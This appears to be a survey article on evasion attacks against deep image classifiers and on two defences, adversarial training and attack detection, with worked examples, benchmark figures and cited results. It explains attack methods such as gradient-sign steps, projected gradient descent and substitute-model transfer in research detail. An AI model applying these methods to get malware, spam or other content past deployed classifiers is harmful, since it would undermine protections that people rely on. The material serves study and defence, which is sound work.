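# Adversarial Training and Detection as Defences Against Evasion Attacks on Deep Networks

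## Evasion attacks and the two ways of defending against them

An evasion attack alters an input at test time so that a trained machine-learning model gets it wrong. In most of the research, the model is an image classifier, a deep network that passes a picture's pixel values through many layers of arithmetic and returns one label from a fixed list. The constants in that arithmetic, called weights, come from training on labelled pictures. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example, and to a person it often looks no different from the original. Unlike poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the training data, evasion changes only the input to the finished model.

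Security is the obvious reason to study evasion attacks. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, mention malware and spam that get past a filter, advertisements that get past an ad-blocker, and road signs that a self-driving car misreads, though they concede that few real attackers have a financial motive to target cars. They add that attacks are useful even where no attacker exists, because a deliberate search for the worst case can find failures that random testing would probably miss. If a system fails once in a billion random trials, a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure.

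Defenders can respond in two ways. The first is adversarial training, which trains the network on correctly labelled, attacked versions of its training inputs so that it learns to classify attacked inputs correctly. The second is to add a detector that decides whether an attacker has altered an input. If the detector decides that an input has been altered, the system rejects it, meaning that it declines to classify it.

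### The perturbation budget

An attacker with no limits could swap a photograph of a cat for one of a dog, and the classifier would be right to answer "dog". Researchers therefore test with a fixed perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), which is the largest change the attacker may make as measured by a stated distance. Most work on images uses one of two distances. The maximum-change distance (ℓ∞) is the largest change to any single pixel value. The Euclidean distance (ℓ2) is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values, so an attacker can stay within the budget by making large changes to a few pixels or small changes to all of them.

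Three image sets recur in the literature. MNIST contains greyscale images of handwritten digits, 28 by 28 pixels. CIFAR-10 contains colour photographs, 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks. ImageNet contains much larger photographs, usually sorted into a thousand classes. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of attack-resistant image classifiers, adopted the budgets that have become customary, which are a maximum change of 8/255 or a Euclidean distance of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, and a maximum change of 4/255 on ImageNet. Digital images usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets every value in the picture move at once by up to eight steps. The budgets are meant to be small enough that no change within them alters what the picture shows.

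Researchers seem to accept that these budgets are a convenience. A malware author, for example, doesn't need to keep a change small, only to keep the malware working. Carlini and colleagues call the distance-based setting "highly limited" but defend it because it is precise enough to test and because a model that fails against tiny changes will almost certainly fail against a realistic attacker too. Withstanding tiny changes, however, doesn't show that a model would withstand a realistic attacker. A single budget can also mislead, because a classifier that remains accurate at ε may fail just beyond it. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, a history and survey of the field, recommend plotting accuracy against a growing budget instead of reporting one point.

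### Why tiny changes are enough

The standard explanation comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, and it needs only multiplication. Take a classifier that multiplies each pixel value by a weight, adds up the results, and answers "cat" if the total is above zero and "dog" if it is below. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue one. Suppose that every weight is 0.01 in size, some positive and some negative. The attacker raises each value that has a positive weight and lowers each value that has a negative one, always by 8/255, or about 0.031. One such change moves the score by 0.0003, which is nothing. But all 3,072 changes push the same way, and together they move it by

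3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.96.

An attacker can now push any image whose score lies within 0.96 of zero to the wrong side of zero. In general, the maximum shift is the budget times the average absolute weight times the number of inputs. The budget limits the change to each pixel and stays the same however many pixels there are, so higher-resolution images can let an attacker shift the score further. Under the Euclidean budget of 0.5, the same classifier's score could move by about 0.28.

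Random noise that moved each of the 3,072 values up or down by 8/255 with equal probability would typically shift the score by about 0.017, some 55 times less than the attack, because the changes would mostly cancel. This is why a classifier can label a grainy photograph correctly and still fail on a clean-looking one. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) showed the contrast on MNIST in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. The classifier still got about half the digits right when heavy random noise made them hardly readable, but adversarial changes roughly a sixteenth of that size reduced its accuracy to zero.

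Goodfellow and colleagues argue that deep networks are nearly linear, because designers favour components that behave almost linearly and so train easily. Their evidence is that the fast gradient sign method, which was derived for linear models, also works on deep ones. The method computes the gradient of the loss. The loss measures how badly the network's output fits the true label, and the gradient gives, for each pixel value, how fast the loss rises as that value rises. The method then moves every value, in a single step, by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss. On MNIST, with a generous budget of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, this made a multi-layer network misclassify 89.4% of the test digits.

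### Projected gradient descent

One step is crude, since the gradient at the original image may be a poor guide to the loss some distance away. *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, a study of how attacks move through the space of images, recounts that the single-step method turned out to understate how vulnerable networks are in the worst case, and *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) treats projected gradient descent, or PGD, as the answer to that problem. PGD takes many small steps and looks again at the gradient after each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the step for a maximum-change budget essentially as

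xₜ₊₁ = Π[ xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)) ].

Here xₜ is the image after t steps, y is its true label, L is the loss and ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. The sign function keeps only whether each gradient entry is positive or negative, and α is the step size. The projection Π moves an image that has left the budget back to the nearest image inside it. For example, with a budget of 8/255 and steps of 2/255, a pixel value already 7/255 above its original would go to 9/255 above, and the projection returns it to 8/255 above. The attack usually begins at a random point within the budget, and an attacker can run it many times from different starting points.

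Such a search is not guaranteed to find the most damaging change, because the loss of a deep network has many separate peaks. To see how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. The runs ended at peaks that were far apart but nearly equal in height, with no outliers. From this they conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients will do much better than PGD, though they granted that an isolated, much higher peak could exist where such a search would not find it. They also put PGD inside the training loop, which is the basis of modern adversarial training.

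### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's weights and defences. PGD is a white-box attack because it needs the weights to compute the gradient. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send inputs and read outputs.

Keeping a network's weights secret gives limited protection, because an attacker can train a substitute model, attack that, and send the results to the real target. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, which first appeared in 2013, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) tested this on classifiers that flag malicious PDF files. They trained substitutes on just 100 files, with labels obtained from the target, and evaded the target almost as often as an attacker with full knowledge did. Attacks do not always transfer this well. Szegedy and colleagues made adversarial digits for each of two small networks of different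 sizes and tested them on the other network. One network misclassified 20% of the digits it was given, and the other misclassified under 7%.

Kerckhoffs' principle, an old rule in security research, is to assume that the enemy knows how the system works and to keep secret only something small and replaceable, like a cryptographic key. Carlini and colleagues apply it to evasion and ask for white-box tests, reasoning that a defence which survives an attacker with full knowledge will also survive one with less. Miller, Xiang and Kesidis (2019), however, in their review of defences, *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification*, accept that an attacker may know the classifier but find it less plausible that the attacker also knows everything about a detector running beside it. That may be true of some deployments, but it is a weak basis for a security claim because the protection lasts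 only until the detector's design leaks.

An adaptive attack is designed against the particular defence under test. If a defence flattens the network's gradients, for example, PGD has no direction to follow and stalls. The defence looks strong, but the adversarial examples all still exist. Researchers call this failure gradient masking, and it has led to much false optimism about defences. An attacker who knows how the defence works can use a different loss function, or query the model and work from its outputs. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen defences from leading conferences, even though the inventors of those defences had attempted adaptive tests of their own. No single strategy would have broken all thirteen, and they conclude that this kind of testing cannot be automated.

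### Measuring accuracy under attack

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered inputs that the system classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly under every attack within the budget. Neither measure counts rejecting an attack as a success, so work on detection needs a third measure. Robust accuracy with detection is the share of inputs that the system classifies correctly when clean, and either classifies correctly or rejects when attacked.

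The table applies all three to ten imagined inputs. The third column gives the worst result an attacker can force within the budget, counting a wrong answer as worse than a rejection.

| Input | Result when unaltered | Worst result under attack | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Robust accuracy with detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | correct | correct | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | correct | correct | yes | yes | yes |
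| 3 | correct | correct | yes | yes | yes |
| 4 | correct | correct | yes | yes | yes |
| 5 | correct | rejected | yes | no | yes |
| 6 | correct | rejected | yes | no | yes |
| 7 | correct | wrong | yes | no | no |
| 8 | correct | wrong | yes | no | no |
| 9 | rejected | rejected | no | no | no |
| 10 | wrong | wrong | no | no | no |
| **Score** | | | **80%** | **40%** | **60%** |

Input 9 is a false alarm, which makes the false positive rate (the share of unaltered inputs that the detector rejects) 10%. It scores zero in every column because each score requires the clean input to be classified correctly. Without that requirement, a detector that rejected everything would score 100%. Inputs 5 and 6 account for the whole gap between 40% and 60%. Whether they should count as successes depends on the use. For a mail filter that passes doubtful attachments to a person, a rejection is close to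 a success. For a car that needs to identify what is in front of it, a rejection is a problem, as is a misclassification.

Miller and colleagues also want researchers to report how often an attack both changes the classifier's decision and escapes the detector. They point out that a stronger attack is not always better against a detector, since larger changes may be easier to spot.

Nobody can measure robust accuracy exactly for a network of useful size, because the definition covers every possible change within the budget, and checking them all is intractable. Running an attack gives an upper bound, since any input the attack breaks is certainly not robust, while an input that survives might still fail against a stronger one. A certified defence gives a lower bound, often a very cautious one, by proving for individual inputs that no change within the budget can succeed.

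Published figures for robust accuracy are only as reliable as the attacks used to measure them, and for years many of those attacks were weak. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced part of the problem to PGD. It uses a fixed step size, and a bad choice weakens the attack. Its usual loss function, cross-entropy, is also sensitive to the scale of the network's output scores. Multiplying all the scores by a large constant changes none of the network's decisions, but it makes the network so confident that the computed gradient rounds to zero. They found a published CIFAR-10 model in which almost every entry of the gradient had vanished in this way, so PGD achieved little. Dividing the scores by a constant made the attack far more effective.

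Croce and Hein's AutoAttack is a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning by the user. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one with the cross-entropy loss and the other with a loss that does not change when the model's logits are rescaled. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that alters the decision. The fourth, Square Attack, is a black-box method that uses no gradients, which makes it a check on gradient masking. An input counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. Croce and Hein ran the set on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases, robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported, and for 13 models it was lower by more than 10%.

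RobustBench ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack, and also accepts results from outsiders who find a stronger attack. To keep the ranking trustworthy, Croce and colleagues exclude classifiers that have zero gradients, behave randomly, or run an optimisation procedure on each input, because these features often obstruct the standard attacks without adding much real robustness. The ranking has worked well for adversarial training but is less useful for detectors, because its robust accuracy counts only correct classifications and gives no credit for rejecting an attack. Even for the models the ranking covers, AutoAttack is a fixed set of attacks and so cannot be adaptive, and Croce and Hein present it as the minimum that a new defence should face.

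### From spam filters to deep networks

Both kinds of defence predate the deep networks they now protect. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, studied a spam filter that scores each message by its words. Their simulated spammer could add up to 20 harmless words to a message. The ordinary filter missed 94 of 481 spam messages before the attack and all of them after it. They then built a filter that computed how the spammer would alter each message and adjusted its probabilities to match. It missed 93 and blocked no legitimate mail.

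That is a striking recovery, but the conditions favoured the filter. It had exact information about the spammer's costs and strategy, and the spammer assumed that the filter had no defence, so the attack was not adaptive. Dalvi and colleagues also ran the contest over many rounds, retraining a filter on the altered messages each time. When the spammer could only add words, the filter's performance kept swinging between two levels. Once the spammer had overused certain words, the filter stopped treating them as signs of legitimate mail. The spammer then dropped those words, and the filter went back to treating them as signs of legitimate mail.

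Gradient attacks arrived about a decade later, from two groups with different aims. Biggio and colleagues came from computer security. Their attack follows the gradient of the classifier's score and projects the result back inside a distance limit, much as PGD does. On MNIST, it altered a "3" so that a linear classifier labelled it a "7". Against a linear detector of malicious PDF files, which counts keywords in a file's structure, it almost always succeeded after adding five to ten keywords. In an early example of a weak attack making a classifier look robust, neural networks at first seemed much harder to evade because their score was nearly flat in places and the search stalled there. The attack succeeded once the researchers added a term that drew the search towards the features of legitimate files.

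Szegedy and colleagues were trying to understand what deep networks learn. According to Biggio and Roli, they searched for the smallest change that would alter a network's answer and expected it to be meaningful, such as a different background or shape. Instead, they found barely visible changes that worked for every network they studied and every image they tried. In one set of examples, a network trained on ImageNet labelled a series of unrelated pictures "ostrich". This result, more than the earlier work on spam and malware, set off the rush of attacks and defences for deep networks.

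Biggio and Roli divide defences into reactive measures, such as retraining after an attack has been discovered, and proactive ones, which anticipate attacks. They then divide the proactive defences by what they assume about the attacker. Security by obscurity hides information from a black-box attacker, for instance by adding randomness to the outputs. Security by design assumes a white-box attacker and comprises robust learning and attack detection. Robust learning includes adversarial training, game-theoretic methods that model attacker and defender as players, and training penalties that make a classifier less sensitive to small changes. For deep networks, adversarial training soon became the leading robust learning method, and in 2020 Croce and Hein described it as one of the few defences that nobody had yet defeated.

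## How adversarial training works and how much robustness it gives

Ordinary training searches for weights that make the loss small on average over the training images. Adversarial training searches for weights that keep the loss small even after an attacker has made the most damaging change that the budget allows to each image. Mądry and colleagues wrote this goal as a min-max objective:

min_θ E[ max_δ L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

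Here θ is the network's weights, δ is the change to the image x, with every entry of δ between −ε and ε, and E is the average over images. The inner maximum is the attack and the outer minimum is the training. If some weights brought the whole expression close to zero, almost no image would have a change within these limits that fools the network, however an attacker searched for one. Training only approximates this objective, because it uses the result of PGD in place of the true inner maximum.

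### One training step

Mądry and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255 and seven attack steps of 2/255, so a colour value of 100, on the scale from 0 to 255, could end anywhere from 92 to 108. The attack first moves the value to a random point in that range, say 97. If raising the value raises the loss at every step, the first five steps take it to 99, 101, 103, 105 and 107. The sixth would take it to 109, which is outside the budget, so the projection puts it back to 108. The seventh would take it to 110, and the projection again returns it to 108. If the gradient had changed sign before the seventh step, the value would have moved down to 106. The other 3,071 values in the image move at the same time, each up or down according to the sign of its own gradient.

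The network then classifies the attacked image, and the training procedure computes the loss against the original label. This time it takes the gradient with respect to the weights and adjusts them slightly to lower the loss. In practice it averages the gradients over a batch of images, often 128. When the same image comes up again, the attack starts from a new random point and the network has changed, so Mądry and colleagues saw no benefit in running several attacks on each image within one step.

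The weight update treats the attacked image as fixed, although the worst case depends on the weights. Danskin's theorem justifies this for smooth functions. If δ is the true worst case, the gradient computed there is also the gradient of the inner maximum. Adversarial training of deep networks doesn't meet these conditions, because some network components aren't smooth and PGD finds only an approximate worst case. Mądry and colleagues relied on experiment instead, and found that the loss on attacked images fell steadily during training.

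A network also needs to be larger to resist attacks, because it has to put every altered version of a training image within the budget, not just the image itself, on the right side of its decision boundary. These versions fill a box around the image, and separating boxes takes a more intricate boundary than separating points. Mądry and colleagues found that very small MNIST networks classified digits accurately after ordinary training but predicted the same class for every image when trained against PGD.

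Their wide CIFAR-10 network reached 87.3% clean accuracy, compared with 95.2% after ordinary training. It classified 56.1% of images correctly under a one-step attack, 50.0% under the seven-step attack used in training, and 45.8% under a 20-step version.

### TRADES and the weight on robustness

The min-max objective has no setting for how much clean accuracy to give up. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, added one. They split the errors under attack into two parts: images that the network gets wrong anyway, and images that it gets right but that lie close enough to the decision boundary for an attacker to push them across. Their method, TRADES, gives each part its own term in the loss:

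L(f(x), y) + β · max_δ L(f(x), f(x + δ)).

The first term compares the network's output on the clean image, f(x), with the true label. The second compares f(x) with the network's output on the attacked image, without using the label. The weight β (1/λ in Zhang and colleagues' notation) sets how much the second term counts. That term usually measures the difference with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are the same and grows as they differ more.

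Suppose a two-class network gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 on a clean picture of a cat and 0.6 on the attacked version. The first term is about 0.11 and the second term, the divergence, is about 0.31. With β = 1 the total is 0.42. With β = 6 it is 1.97, of which the second term makes up 95%, so training will mainly make the two outputs agree. One way to do this is to make the network less confident about the clean picture. In the extreme case, the network gives the same output for every image, which reduces the second term to zero but leaves the network unable to tell the classes apart.

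Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a fairly small network, with ten different weights. The table gives five of their CIFAR-10 results, with robust accuracy measured by 20-step PGD.

| Weight β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 0.4 | 87.9% | 41.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 3 | 83.8% | 49.7% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

The first increase, from 0.1 to 0.4, raises robust accuracy by 15 points and lowers clean accuracy by 3.4. The last, from 3 to 5, raises robust accuracy by one point and lowers clean accuracy by 2.1. Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, also found that a higher weight on robustness lowered clean accuracy and raised robust accuracy, using a different training method and two sizes of network. On a larger network, TRADES with a weight of 6 scored 84.9% clean and 56.6% under PGD, while a model from Mądry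 and colleagues scored 87.3% and 47.0% in the same test.

The trade-off can be unavoidable, as an example from Zhang and colleagues shows. They cut a line into strips as wide as the budget and label the strips alternately "positive" and "negative". A classifier that gets every point right can be fooled at every point, because the next strip is always within reach. One that always answers "positive" is wrong half the time, but attacks cannot increase its error. The trade-off arises here because the true label changes within the budget. The usual image budgets are too small for that, so a classifier that is both accurate and robust should be possible in principle. On MNIST, Zhang and colleagues raised the weight from 0.1 to 5 and lost only a quarter of a point of clean accuracy. On harder images, at least part of the trade-off probably comes from having too little data or too small a network.

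### Synthetic images and averaged weights

Resistance to attack carries over poorly from training images to new ones. In *MeanSparse*, Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024) tested one of the leading CIFAR-10 models on both. Its clean accuracy fell about six points, from 99.2% on the training images to 93.3% on the test images. Under one of AutoAttack's gradient attacks, its accuracy fell almost twenty points, from 93.4% to 73.9%.

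More training images are the natural remedy, and even unlabelled ones are useful because the second term of TRADES needs no label. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) combines TRADES with robust self-training. An ordinary network first labels a set of extra images, and a second network then trains on clean and attacked versions of them alongside the original data.

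CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so researchers now often train an image generator on them and have it produce millions more. On RobustBench, a small ResNet-18-type network trained with an additional 100 million synthetic images reached 58.5% robust accuracy. Networks of about that size trained on CIFAR-10 alone reach about 50%, though differences in method account for some of the gap. According to Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, earlier work found that the quality of synthetic images matters a good deal and that poor ones limit the benefit of adding more. They also mention an estimate that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90%, partly because some attacked images fool people too.

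Weight averaging is an addition that needs less computation. The training procedure keeps a second copy of the weights and, after each update, moves the copy a small fraction of the way towards the current weights. If the fraction is one thousandth, the copy is roughly an average over the last thousand updates. Testing then uses the copy. Adversarial training makes the weights fluctuate because the attacks change whenever the network does, and averaging smooths out these fluctuations. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports 50.5% accuracy under a strong set of attacks for a ResNet-18 trained with multi-step PGD and weight averaging.

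### Where robustness stands

In 2017, Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network scored 45.8% under PGD at a budget of 8/255. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) put the leading AutoAttack scores at around 60%. In 2024, Amini and colleagues reached 75.28%.

They did so by freezing the weights of the model that led the ranking and inserting a filter before every activation function, the simple non-linear operation that follows each layer's arithmetic. The filter, called MeanSparse, uses the mean and standard deviation of each channel (one of the parallel sets of values inside a layer) over the training images. It replaces any value within a set number of standard deviations of the mean with the mean, and leaves other values unchanged. With a mean of 1.0, a standard deviation of 0.5 and a threshold of 0.2 standard deviations, every value between 0.9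 and 1.1 becomes 1.0. Amini and colleagues argue that such small variations carry little information about the picture but that an attacker can exploit them. The filter raised robust accuracy from 73.71% to 75.28% and lowered clean accuracy by 0.05 percentage points.

A filter that flattens small variations also flattens gradients, so part of the gain could be gradient masking. Amini and colleagues tested this on a ResNet-18 and found that the filter raised accuracy under the gradient-free Square Attack from 57.4% to 60.3%. Their adaptive attack, which avoids changes the filter would block, reduced accuracy only to 53.6%, from 53.9% under ordinary PGD. The unfiltered network had 51.6%. These results are encouraging, but the network is much smaller than the record holder, and the adaptive attack still computed its gradients through the filter, whereas an attacker could compute them as if the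 filter were absent. Even if the whole gain disappeared, the underlying model would still have its 73.71%.

Of the 10,000 test images, the record model classifies 9,363 correctly when they are unaltered and 7,528 under AutoAttack. An attacker can therefore still make it misclassify almost one in five of the images it would otherwise get right, using changes that most people would not notice.

Papers on adversarial training seldom report how accurate an ordinary network would have been. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) makes this comparison for all 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench. The table gives the average difference in clean accuracy, in percentage points, between these models and three sets of ordinary ones: the best model on record, a model with the same or a similar architecture, and a model with exactly the same architecture. CIFAR-100 has images of the same size as those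 in CIFAR-10 but divides them into 100 classes.

| Images and budget | Robust models | Gap to best ordinary model | Gap to same or similar architecture | Gap to same architecture only | Most robust model (clean / robust) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, maximum change 8/255 | 98 | −12.0 | −7.6 | −7.9 | 93.6% / 75.28% |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean distance 0.5 | 20 | −7.7 | −3.5 | −4.0 | 95.5% / 87.28% |
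| CIFAR-100, maximum change 8/255 | 38 | −29.5 | −17.5 | −14.0 | 75.1% / 44.78% |
| ImageNet, maximum change 4/255 | 30 | −17.9 | −8.5 | −8.5 | 78.8% / 62.12% |

MeanSparse models are the most robust in all four rows. The gap to the best ordinary model overstates how much adversarial training reduces accuracy, because the best ordinary models often have newer architectures or have trained on far more data. The matched comparisons are fairer but still rough, because about half use a related architecture rather than the same one, and the ordinary models' accuracies come from published papers with differing training methods. For CIFAR-100, only ten models have an exact match.

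Training the same network both ways measures the loss of clean accuracy more directly. Amini and colleagues' ResNet-18 had a clean accuracy of 94.4% after ordinary training and 84.6% after adversarial training. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) reports a loss of about ten points on ImageNet for three sizes of vision transformer, a type of network that processes a picture as a series of patches. On CIFAR-10, the strongest models now avoid most of this loss. The record holder's 93.6% is about two points below the 95% to 96% that Bunzel lists for ordinary networks of a similar design. On CIFAR-100, the most robust model is still 20 points below the most similar ordinary network.

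Bunzel's comparison stops at 2024, the date of the newest models on RobustBench. In *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026), Wang replaced the last layer of an existing robust model with one that compares an image's features with a typical example of each class and chooses the nearest. Wang reported that this raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 74.1% to 76.4% and lowered clean accuracy from 93.7% to 91.9%.

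The result isn't directly comparable with the ranking. Wang's typical examples depend partly on the network's initial predictions for the other images in the batch, so a tiny change to the input can make the output jump, and ordinary gradient attacks work badly. Wang acknowledged this and devised a separate test. It attacks the original last layer and a smoothed copy of the new one, tries the resulting adversarial images on the real model, and adds Square Attack. This is a sensible adaptive test, but outsiders have often broken defences of this kind that had passed their inventors' tests.

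*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) presents another method that modifies existing networks. It raised the accuracy of an adversarially trained ResNet-18 under a set of gradient attacks by five points, with a modest drop in clean accuracy. These gains are on smaller networks and do not beat the record. Progress since 2024 seems to have come from additions that each raised accuracy by a few points.

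### Overfitting to the training attack

How well the defence works depends on the attack used in training. A single-step attack takes much less computation than PGD and works well enough at small perturbation budgets. At larger budgets, Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained on single-step attacks had no resistance to PGD. The single step produces such a narrow range of attacked images that the network can learn to handle them without learning to resist other attacks.

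Researchers call the sudden form of this failure catastrophic overfitting. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports that on CIFAR-10, training with the fast gradient sign method at a budget of 4/255 gave 87.9% clean accuracy and 61.6% accuracy under AutoAttack. At 16/255, clean accuracy was still 74.6%, but accuracy under AutoAttack was zero. A developer who measured only clean accuracy, or accuracy under the training attack, would not notice the failure.

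Better single-step methods can give nearly as much robustness as multi-step training, at least for small networks. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, the basic fast method collapsed in about half of its runs at 8/255. With a safeguard added, none of four runs collapsed, and the networks scored 50.4% under strong attacks, compared with 50.5% for multi-step training with weight averaging under the same attacks.

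Multi-step training has a milder form of the problem. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a review of robustness testing, describes a finding by Li and colleagues that TRADES can mask gradients under some combinations of batch size, learning rate and weight. A TRADES model tested only against PGD may therefore be less robust than it appears.

### Larger budgets and other distances

An adversarially trained network keeps some resistance to perturbations larger than its training budget, but that resistance declines quickly as the perturbations grow. Amini and colleagues used AutoAttack's two gradient attacks to test two ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10, one with ordinary training and one with adversarial training at a budget of 8/255.

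| Test budget | Ordinary training | Adversarial training at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean) | 94.4% | 84.6% |
| 1/255 | 49.1% | 81.1% |
| 2/255 | 4.9% | 77.7% |
| 4/255 | 0.0% | 68.9% |
| 8/255 | 0.0% | 49.1% |
| 12/255 | not tested | 28.1% |
| 16/255 | not tested | 12.0% |

The adversarially trained network is far more robust than the ordinarily trained one at every budget tested on both. But at twice its training budget, it does little better than guessing, which would get 10% right.

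Training against an attacker with a larger budget helps, but it considerably lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs. In the 2025 study of catastrophic overfitting, networks of the same type were trained with the best single-step method and tested at the budget used in training. Accuracy was 85.7% on clean inputs and 62.1% under AutoAttack at a budget of 4/255, and fell to 58.4% and 25.9% at 16/255.

Changing the distance measure can reduce accuracy more than enlarging the budget. Some protection carries over between distance measures. Amini and colleagues' ResNet-18, trained against maximum-change attacks, classified 60.0% of images correctly under a Euclidean budget of 0.5. Much more damaging are attacks that alter only a set number of pixels but can change each by any amount, so a colour value can move by up to 255 steps instead of 8. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026)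 tests a ResNet-18 trained against maximum-change attacks. When the attacker could alter 20 of an image's 1,024 pixels, the strongest attacks left only about 5% of images correctly classified.

One response is to train directly on few-pixel attacks. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) did this with a similar small network. Simple single-step training collapsed, leaving no robust accuracy at 20 pixels, but a version that smooths the loss reached 63.0%. That figure is probably a little high, since *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* describes a newer attack that breaks many images the older set of attacks missed. Even so, the defence clearly works against the attack it trains on, though the defender has to know which attack to expect.

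### An experiment on unseen attacks

Zimmerli and colleagues tested what happens when the defender guesses the attack roughly right. Their attack lays a semi-transparent pattern of coloured geometric shapes over a photograph, with no limit on the distance between the altered image and the original. People can plainly see the pattern but can still tell what the photograph shows.

The researchers took three copies of ResNet50, pretrained on ImageNet, and trained each for three more passes through the data with patterns laid over half of the images. The first copy saw one pattern in one colour scheme, the second saw the same pattern in two colour schemes, and the third saw random patterns in those two colour schemes. They then tested the networks on a range of patterns, including one in a new colour scheme and one rotated by 45 degrees.

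The training carried over to patterns with a different structure but not to different colours. The networks had apparently learned to ignore many kinds of shapes, but only in familiar colours.

The failure is harder to excuse given how well people performed. Six participants sorted photographs into ten classes, with 25 pictures at each of four levels of opacity, from no pattern to one twice as opaque as in the training. They scored above 93% at every level. The first retrained network was tested on a different pattern from the one it had trained on, but in familiar colours. It held up far better than the untreated models, several of which deteriorated badly at the lightest level.

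The experiment covered only one architecture and three training set-ups. Unlike PGD perturbations, the patterns came from a fixed procedure and did not adapt to the network, so the training resembled ordinary data augmentation more than the min-max objective. This makes the result worse for the defender, because a simple change of colour defeated the training without any search for the network's weak points.

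### Training on several kinds of attack

Adversarial training can use many kinds of attack at once. For each image, it can run several attacks and either average the losses or use only the highest. This extends the inner maximum of the min-max objective to a larger set of changes to the image. Each added attack makes training slower.

Talluri reports that Dai and colleagues (2023) tested 16 defended models against nine kinds of attack, each at 20 strengths. Several models did well on average, but accuracy fell below random guessing when the attacker could choose the most damaging attack. In Talluri's own tests of leading CIFAR-10 models, worst-case accuracy across different kinds of attack was 23.5 points lower than average accuracy. Worst-case accuracy is the relevant figure for security because attackers can choose which attack to use.

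Dai and colleagues later proposed continual robust training, which adds new attacks to the training as they appear. It penalizes changes in the network's output scores to preserve resistance to earlier attacks. Talluri reports that the networks kept more of that resistance in tests on more than 100 combinations of attacks. The method still doesn't guarantee resistance to a kind of attack the defender has not yet seen, so a new attack may succeed until the defender retrains the network.

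## How detectors recognise and reject attacked inputs

A detector usually leaves the classifier unchanged. It computes a score for each input, and the system rejects the input if the score falls on the wrong side of a threshold. The scores of clean and attacked inputs nearly always overlap, so a threshold that catches more attacks also rejects more clean inputs. The designer therefore has to choose what to measure and how many false alarms to accept.

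### Training a network to spot attacks

The most direct method is to train a classifier to distinguish attacked inputs from clean ones. In *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017) took an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with 91.3% accuracy on clean images, froze its weights and attached a small second network to one of its middle layers. This subnetwork receives the features that the layer computes for an image and outputs the probability that the image is adversarial. They attacked each of 45,000 training images and trained the subnetwork on both versions, labelled as clean or adversarial.

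Metzen and colleagues measure success by detectability, the subnetwork's accuracy on a test set of half clean and half attacked images, so guessing would score 50%. Detectability was above 80% for every attack that cut the classifier's accuracy to below 30%, and above 90% for those that cut it to below 10%. People could not see the changes any of these attacks made. Metzen and colleagues suggest that attacks push images away from natural ones in fairly regular directions, towards nearby class boundaries, and that the subnetwork learns to recognise those directions.

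A detectability of 90% can correspond to a false positive rate anywhere from 0%, if the subnetwork misses 20% of attacks, to 20%, if it catches them all. To get a false positive rate of, say, 1%, a defender can run the subnetwork on clean images from outside its training set and put the threshold at the probability that only 1% of them exceed.

This kind of detector works only if future attacks resemble the ones it was trained on, which is also a weakness of adversarial training. On ten ImageNet classes, a subnetwork trained on the fast gradient sign method was 89% accurate on that attack but only 61% accurate on a version of DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest change that crosses a class boundary. A subnetwork trained on another version of DeepFool scored between 81% and 91% on all five attacks in the test. When an attacker followed the gradients of both the classifier and the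 detector, the original CIFAR-10 subnetwork was, at some settings, little better than chance.

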